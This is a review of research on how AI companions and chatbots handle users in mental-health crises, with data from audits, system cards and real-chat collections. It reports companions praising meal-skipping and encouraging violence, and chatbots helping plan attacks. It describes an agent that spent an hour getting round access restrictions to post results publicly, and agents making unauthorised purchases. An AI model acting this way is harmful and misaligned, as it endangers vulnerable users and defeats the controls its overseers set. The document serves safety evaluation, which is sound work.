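*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, an app that gives each user one companion. Its nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or a misogynist "incel" identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote their messages, and a second program checked that each message suited the user and the situation.

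Each simulated user first spent about 40 exchanges telling Replika about family, work and hobbies, because companion apps often behave differently with new accounts. The user then raised risky subjects, with up to 15 turns on each. Some were specific to the user's condition, such as a plan to skip meals, and others were common to all nine users, such as sexual role-play and sharing bank details.

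A judge model labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 responses harmful. Those responses include the friendly warm-up exchanges, which lower the rate. Going by the rates for individual subjects, the judge labelled about 18% of responses harmful once the risky subjects began.

| Subject raised by the simulated user | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Extreme exercise after eating | 62.5% |
| Vow to skip meals | 56.2% |
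| Nightly drinking to manage flashbacks | 56.2% |
| Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0.0% |
| Panic over a small mistake | 0.0% |

Each rate in the table comes from about 30 responses to two simulated users, so only the large differences are meaningful. Replika did best on some of the most obvious dangers and worst on several that can look like self-discipline. When a user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika praised the user's determination and promised to support the plan. The invented message to Mara about skipping dinner raises the same problem, but the Replika user stated the plan openly, so Replika didn't need to remember anything to recognise the problem.

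Few of these responses were hostile. Juneja and Lomidze classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or as echoing the user, and only 1.4% as refusing or setting a limit. Of the supportive replies to users who announced a risky intention, 71.8% were harmful. A filter for abusive language or dangerous instructions would probably miss most of these harmful replies.

The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI, where 35.7% of 1,586 responses were harmful. They used two ordinary romantic characters and avoided ones with names such as "Alice the Bully", so openly toxic characters didn't inflate the rate. Two characters are a tiny sample of the platform, and the differences Wei and colleagues found suggest that other characters could score much better or worse.

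The judge's accuracy is a bigger concern. It agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if about 15% of those responses were harmful, a judge that labelled every response safe would have agreed on about 85%. Replika's true rate of harmful responses could be from about 2% to 28%, depending on whether the judge's mistakes were mostly false alarms or misses. The order of the two apps is more reliable, because the judge would have had to make very different mistakes on each to produce a 20-point gap.

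### Companion apps and general chatbots in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots under the same conditions, in conversations about suicide. Juneja and Lomidze made no such comparison with a general chatbot. The team used the public version of each product in mid-2026. Most of its members work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a public body, and one is from FAR.AI.

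Gemma 3 27B played six users, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The team kept ten conversations of 20 turns for every combination of product, user and version, 960 in total. GPT-5.4 checked each response for nine harmful behaviours, such as minimising the problem, taking the place of professional care or encouraging the plan. A conversation counted as "high-intensity harm" if it contained at least five instances of these behaviours, and one response could contribute several.

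| Product | Conversations with high-intensity harm | Average harmful behaviours per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

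(Some of the averages follow from the paper's figures for each stage or group.)

The companion apps did much worse than three of the general chatbots, but Grok, which was not playing a companion, was in the same range as the apps. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had also rated Grok unsafe for teenagers in January, citing weak safeguards. A product can therefore have a high failure rate without a companion character. Playing a companion also doesn't always lead to a high failure rate, since GPT-5.6 Luna failed in only about 5% of the seven-turn companion dialogues in CompanionEval, although that test defined harm differently.

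The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and their rates differed by no more than 7.5 points, which could be chance with 120 conversations each. The character presented as a best friend was about as dangerous as the bully. This seems to conflict with the large differences between characters that Wei and colleagues found. However, every character scored at least 85% on this measure, which leaves little room for differences to show. The shared model or the platform's own instructions may also matter more in a crisis than the character's manner.

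Some products ranked differently depending on the stage of the crisis. With users who had no plan, Replika averaged 6.0 harmful behaviours per conversation and Grok 8.9. With users who had a plan, Replika averaged 18.0 and Grok 15.1. GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Replika showed twice as many harmful behaviours as GPT-5.5 at the first stage and about 14 times as many at the second. An audit that tested only vague expressions of despair would have missed most of this difference. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may be more sensitive to explicit plans, though that wouldn't explain GPT-5.5's improvement.

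Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. It could therefore have scored as fairly safe on a test that measured only whether a chatbot detected suicide risk.

The percentages in this table are uncertain because the paper reports no check of the judge's verdicts against human labels. Most of the six experts who reviewed the definitions of the behaviours agreed with them, but the judge may still have misapplied them. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and OpenAI was one of the developers under test. Still, the judge's errors would have to be very large and uneven to explain the difference between 10.0% and 92.5%.

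A harm rate can mean little outside the test that produced it, as the two Replika audits show. Juneja and Lomidze found harm in at most 6.2% of responses to suicidal thoughts, while Liao and colleagues found an average of six harmful behaviours in 20 responses to users at a similar stage. These figures are hard to compare because Liao and colleagues' list includes subtler failings, one response can count several times, and Replika may have changed between the two tests. In both audits, Replika was less harmful than Character.AI, so the ranking held despite the large difference in rates.

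Limited evidence also suggests that a ranking from an ordinary benchmark can carry over. Among the general chatbots, Claude did best in the crisis conversations, followed by GPT, Gemini and Grok. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast had finished in the same order in Cisco's single-turn test, with the first two almost tied. In Cisco's multi-turn test, however, Grok with reasoning on was much safer than Gemini. The crisis conversations and Cisco's tests used different versions of the models, and four developers are too few to establish a pattern. A company also can't use the comparison to predict how Character.AI's own model will behave.

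Liao and colleagues say that their data can't determine whether the failures come from training, system prompts, product design or something else.

### ChatGPT before and after a new teen mode

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute came closer to an experiment by testing ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The new mode adds settings, instructions and safety features to the ordinary product for users aged 13 to 17. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. Testers left memory on and used the default settings.

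Before testing, child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts needed a referral to crisis help. The table shows what ChatGPT included in its responses to those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
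| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The averages combine increases and decreases. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use prompts. ChatGPT also provided crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though the clinicians judged that none of them needed it.

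The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk", even though the chatbot generally refused to provide self-harm methods or restrictive diets and refused all romantic and sexual role-play. The clinical reviewers considered much of its advice sound. Its main failure in a crisis was leaving out help that a teenager needed. Most published safety tests check for harmful content, not missing help, so many of these responses could pass them.

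Some failures involved product features that a bare model doesn't have. A tester told ChatGPT about not sleeping for three days and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget this. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it still suggested talking to an adult. In a later conversation about similar symptoms, the app interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. Testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and explicitly said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched on the teen protections.

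Parental alerts also worked poorly. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Longer tests on two older accounts produced four alerts. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

That inference is weaker than the finding itself. The two older accounts sent 792 prompts that warranted crisis help and triggered about one alert for every 200. At that rate, a new account could send 50 such prompts and still have a 78% chance of triggering no alert, even if history made no difference. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it gave another possible reason, that alerts can't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some test accounts had been linked for less time and others for more, and the Institute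 stood by its interpretation. Any of these explanations gives parents reason to worry.

OpenAI disputed the findings more broadly and said the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The Institute concedes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, in which case the differences couldn't be attributed to the teen mode. It also didn't measure how consistently its reviewers scored the responses. These limits affect the before-and-after comparison more than the September results, when ChatGPT offered no crisis resource for about one in four prompts that called for one.

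An earlier test suggests that other chatbots, like ChatGPT, handle some conditions better than others. Common Sense Media's *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but still missed other conditions. Replika's results followed a similar pattern. Developers may have concentrated on the dangers that most concern the public and that existing tests cover most. If so, a good score on suicide prompts would be weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles eating disorders or psychosis.

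### Help with planning violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Eight of the ten chatbots would help plan an attack. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

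Perplexity, a search assistant, and Meta AI did worse on this test than the companion apps. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that both helped in virtually every interaction. Character.AI stood out because it encouraged violence in seven cases. A single ranking can't capture both risks, because counting how often each product helped would make Perplexity look more dangerous, while a user who was already angry might be in more danger from a character that urged an attack.

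The test produced just over 700 responses, or roughly 70 per chatbot, so the rate for each has a margin of error of up to 12 points. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The gap between chatbots that nearly always helped and those that usually refused is too large to be chance, but small differences may not be real.

Gizmodo also describes My AI as a ChatGPT wrapper, an app that passes its users' messages to OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT was among the eight chatbots that helped, while My AI usually refused. Snapchat may have added stricter instructions or filters, or used a different version of the model. Either way, a buyer who judged My AI by ChatGPT's result would have expected it to be less safe than it was. Snapchat could find the cause by sending the same requests to the model with and without its additions, but an outside auditor with an ordinary account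 could not.

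## Developers' reports and records of real conversations

A developer that runs its own app can also read its customers' conversations with the model. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

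The statement referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but did not name any. A wrongful death lawsuit involving a US teenager was part of the background. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. This describes a model that becomes more likely to fail at any given turn, in addition to having more chances to fail. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its main product, so the admission deserves some weight. But the statement included no failure rates by turn, so outsiders can't tell how steep the decline was or when it began.

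### Hard tests and live traffic

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported on an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI tested the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and an automated judge checked whether the responses followed the company's guidelines. OpenAI also estimated how much failures had fallen in live use. The table shows the published compliance rates as failure rates.

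| Area | August version, hard test | October version, hard test | Relative fall on the test | Estimated relative fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Published figures rarely allow this kind of comparison between a test and live use. The improvement in the test carried over to live use in all three areas, though it was smaller in two of them. The close match for self-harm is less informative than it looks, because the live figure also reflects safeguards that OpenAI added to the product.

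The table doesn't show whether the failure rates themselves carried over, because OpenAI gave the live results only as relative changes. Failures could have fallen from about 3% to 1% or from 30% to 10%. OpenAI also warned that the test's error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", because it had picked cases that were likely to make the models fail. The 9% figure is therefore not the chance that ChatGPT would mishandle a message about suicide.

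The live rate is hard to measure directly because the relevant messages are so rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or five in 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would flag four or five real cases and about ten false ones in every 10,000 messages. More than two thirds of the flagged messages would be irrelevant. Expert review also leaves some uncertainty, because clinicians who rated the models' responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

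Rare kinds of conversation can still involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at 1.2 million people a week, based on about 800 million users. ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

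OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from real-world scenarios that were likely to cause failures, and reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. This is higher than the 91% compliance on the general self-harm test, but the two tests used different conversations, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT is safer in long ones. Comparing versions is more useful. When users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the October version was safer than an earlier one, and its safety held up better as conversations went on. Long conversations had apparently been a weakness, and OpenAI reduced it.

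### Safety summaries

A model that behaves well throughout one long conversation can still miss a danger if the warning signs came in an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within and across conversations.

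In internal tests of long single conversations, these updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These results are the main evidence that context and memory can make a product safer.

OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. If 50% is a relative increase in the share of safe responses, that share could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It can't have started above 67%, because the new share can't exceed 100%. On this reading, the earlier system failed at least a third of the long self-harm tests. By the same calculation, it failed at least 28% of the self-harm tests that spanned multiple conversations.

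These minimum failure rates are far above the 5% or less implied by the October result on long conversations. The newer tests were probably harder, since the danger became clear only if the model connected a request with something the user had said before. Long-conversation scores can therefore measure very different things, even from the same developer.

Differences in what the memories contained may explain why this finding also seems to conflict with experiments in which memories made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The memories in those experiments were mostly about hobbies and daily routines, which could make a request look innocent, whereas a safety summary records reasons for caution. The contents of the notes, and how developers have trained the model to use them, may matter more than whether a product has memory.

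The summaries were not always accurate. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as a risk or overlook a real risk. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have made those chats noticeably worse.

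OpenAI describes the summaries as part of ChatGPT, so a company that licenses a model may not get this protection with it. The summaries also cover only acute situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A note that Mara's user had barely eaten since a break-up might not qualify.

### What developers publish about new models

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which accompanied the October 2025 results, added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. OpenAI's later cards also use simulated users who respond to what the model says. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for both fixed conversations and simulated users, so readers can compare four versions of the model on self-harm.

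| Model | Unsafe final responses, fixed conversations | Unsafe messages, simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 12.2% | 8.7% |

The two tests rank the models in the same order. This is weak evidence that rankings transfer between tests, since it covers only one topic and one developer's models, and GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 are close enough to count as a tie. The ranking also doesn't follow release order, so a company can't assume the newest version is the safest.

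The failure rates are harder to compare. In the fixed conversations, OpenAI judged only the model's final response, while with simulated users it judged every response. The 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant is therefore a share of messages, and the card doesn't give the share of conversations that contained a failure. If each conversation had ten responses, that share could be anywhere from about 9%, if the failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to 87%, if no conversation had more than one. If failures were independent, it would be about 60%. A company planning its crisis procedures would need to know which of these figures is closest.

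OpenAI also compared the simulated results with live use. In the simulated emotional reliance test, the share of unsafe messages rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, though the change was not statistically significant. A review during online trials found no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

Some of ChatGPT's safeguards are outside the model. GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe responses to 19.4% of difficult prompts about sexual content, up from 14.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI ran this test without the product's safeguards, including one meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching ChatGPT's users. A company that licensed the same model for a companion app without that safeguard could have a higher failure rate than ChatGPT, even before it added a character.

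OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with attackers who adapt over several turns. OpenAI varies the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. The results show how quickly its resistance declines as an attacker keeps trying; a single success rate would not show this. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and better than GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health conversations with simulated users. OpenAI cautions that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable, because its policies, judges and test material change. Buyers can follow progress more reliably by comparing models within one card.

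The same card shows how much a product's own instructions can change a result. In tests of agents doing office work, OpenAI ran each model with and without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell from 19.7% to 7.2%, slightly lower than Sol's, while Astra's hardly changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%. A company offering an AI companion would benefit from testing its model with and without the character prompt.

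Anthropic's recent cards also report single-turn and multi-turn results separately, and a change in one doesn't always appear in the other. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests in a single message slightly less well than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it roughly matched its predecessor.

Multi-turn tests can also detect changes in manner that a single response can't show. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but tended to raise concerns about a user's purpose earlier in the conversation. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released the next month, behaved similarly to Claude Opus 4.8 over multiple turns. However, some of Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than they should have been in harm-reduction conversations, which aim to make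 a risky activity less dangerous.

None of these results come from a model playing a companion or using ordinary memories of a user's life. The GPT-5.5 Instant card has no section on either. A company adding both features would have to run its own tests, even if its chosen model had excellent multi-turn scores.

Tests can also miss a type of failure altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent, designed to work on its own for long periods, whose limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, the agent was instructed to post results only to Slack but spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access so that it could post them publicly. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring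 limited use.

### The app and the bare model

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its consumer app, than through the API, the service that other companies use to build products. The difference appeared in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, and Anthropic attributed it to safety instructions in the app's system prompt. Anthropic reported a similar benefit for Claude Mythos 5.1.

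In an independent study published in August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found less difference between apps and APIs. It tested 77 model variants with 157 simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Many of these users were designed as difficult cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare their consumer apps with their APIs. The apps displayed banners pointing to sources of help, but the models were otherwise not generally safer there.

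These findings don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic tested harmful requests, many of which a system prompt can tell a model to refuse. Transluce tested responses to people in crisis, where the right response is often harder to put into a rule. *SAFE-Teen* found a similar pattern with mock teenagers. A system prompt greatly reduced romantic and dependent behaviour but did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk.

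Transluce's result suggests that tests of the bare model can be a fair guide to a general-purpose app's safety, at least in mental health crises. But these apps don't give the model a companion character, and the audits found much higher rates of harm in Replika and Character.AI, which do, than in most general chatbots.

The study also found large improvements over time. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never encouraged suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping write farewell notes to relatives. A benchmark made up of requests for suicide methods would probably miss this kind of failure.

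Transluce signed legal agreements with the three developers that gave it access. It published a template of the agreements, along with its transcripts and judging results, so other researchers can look for signs that the arrangement affected the findings.

### Collections of real chats

Simulated conversations depend on what researchers think users will say. Records of real conversations avoid this problem, but someone has to choose which ones to include. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six public collections totalling 2,224,629 conversations. Most came from general chatbot users, while others came from hacking events or from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations".

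An automated scorer rated the user's and the assistant's text for toxicity. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both sides' text was toxic and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's was. They found 36,288 successful jailbreaks, or 1.6% of all conversations, and 73,941 unsuccessful ones. The assistant's text was toxic in about a third of the conversations where the user's was.

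That third isn't comparable to an attack success rate. Two characters swearing at each other in a story would count as a successful jailbreak, but a polite request for bomb-making instructions would count as normal even if the assistant answered it. Many of a companion's worst responses, such as warm praise for skipping meals, would also count as normal because the language is friendly.

The study's main finding is that messages in jailbreak conversations were hardly more complex than those in ordinary ones, on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Creo and colleagues conclude that users rarely develop sophisticated attacks. If so, the adaptive attackers in laboratory tests are much more skilled than most hostile customers. But the study's definition of a jailbreak favours this conclusion, because a sophisticated attack that avoids toxic language would not be counted.

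The records also contain some evidence of improvement in live use. In WildChat, the assistant's toxicity fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, while users' toxicity hardly changed. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to updates to OpenAI's models. But toxicity is only a small part of safety, and those models are long out of date.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected 43,851 conversation snippets from screenshots that 7,074 people posted over five years on Reddit's forum for the companion app Replika. Three language models screened every snippet, and at least two of them flagged 8,666 as potentially unsafe. After further screening and a manual check, 2,123 conversations remained. About 48% of these involved sexual behaviour, while self-harm and manipulation were comparatively rare.

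These percentages reflect two rounds of selection. People are more likely to post a conversation that is funny, shocking or upsetting than one about what to cook, and the researchers then kept mainly the snippets that several models had flagged. This selection casts doubt on Ren and colleagues' suggestion that the mix of categories reflects how common each problem is in real use. A user might share a strange flirtation but never a conversation about suicide, for example. The collection can show that a type of failure occurs in a real product, but not how often.

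It also provides little evidence about long relationships. The conversations average seven messages, and the longest, at 50, is shorter than a typical day's exchange in *RealCompanion*. A screenshot doesn't include what the companion remembered from previous weeks, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a response was thoughtful or dangerous.

The collection is more useful for testing judges. Ren and colleagues had 20 models sort the conversations into eight types of harm and a harmless category, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 86%. Even strong models had trouble with manipulation and often flagged harmless conversations as harmful. The true accuracy is uncertain because one person labelled the conversations and revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which probably made the models look more accurate.

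Developers have much better records, but privacy limits what they can release. Transluce worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to publish MHUsage, a privacy-protecting dataset on how people talk about mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used this kind of information to make its simulated users more realistic. A similar dataset from a companion app would help testers choose conversations that resemble how people actually use the app.

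### How common long conversations are

The total number of failures depends on both how a model behaves in long conversations and how many conversations are long. The table uses a hypothetical model that gives an unsafe response one time in 10,000 during the first 20 responses of a conversation and one time in 1,000 after that. Short conversations in the table contain five responses, and long ones contain 100.

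| Product | Share of conversations that are long | Unsafe responses per million | Share of unsafe responses that occur in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1% | 221 | 62% |
| Companion app | 50% | 786 | 99% |

A test of short conversations would predict 100 unsafe responses per million for both products. The real rate is more than twice that in the general chatbot and almost eight times that in the companion app, though the model behaves identically in both. Even in the general chatbot, the 1% of conversations that are long produce most of the unsafe responses. If the model didn't become less safe as conversations got longer, both products would have 100 unsafe responses per million, but companion app users would still encounter more of them per conversation.

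Random samples also capture few long conversations because they are rare. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from this chatbot would include about ten long ones and, on average, between one and two unsafe responses. Researchers would learn more by oversampling long conversations and then weighting the results by how common such conversations are.

Existing records suggest that conversation length differs greatly between products. Conversations of more than 100 exchanges are extremely rare in WildChat, but at the average pace in *RealCompanion*, a companion app's user would pass 100 within days. However, that average is based on only ten people. An app may also divide a user's messages into separate sessions or remove old ones from the model's input, so the model could receive much less history than the user has written.

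OpenAI's October 2025 estimates count the users and messages that show signs of distress but do not include the length of those users' conversations. People in distress may also have the longest conversations. If they do, the failure rate for the most vulnerable users would be higher than the product's average suggests. A developer could check this by reporting failures by conversation length, separately for users who show signs of distress and for everyone else.
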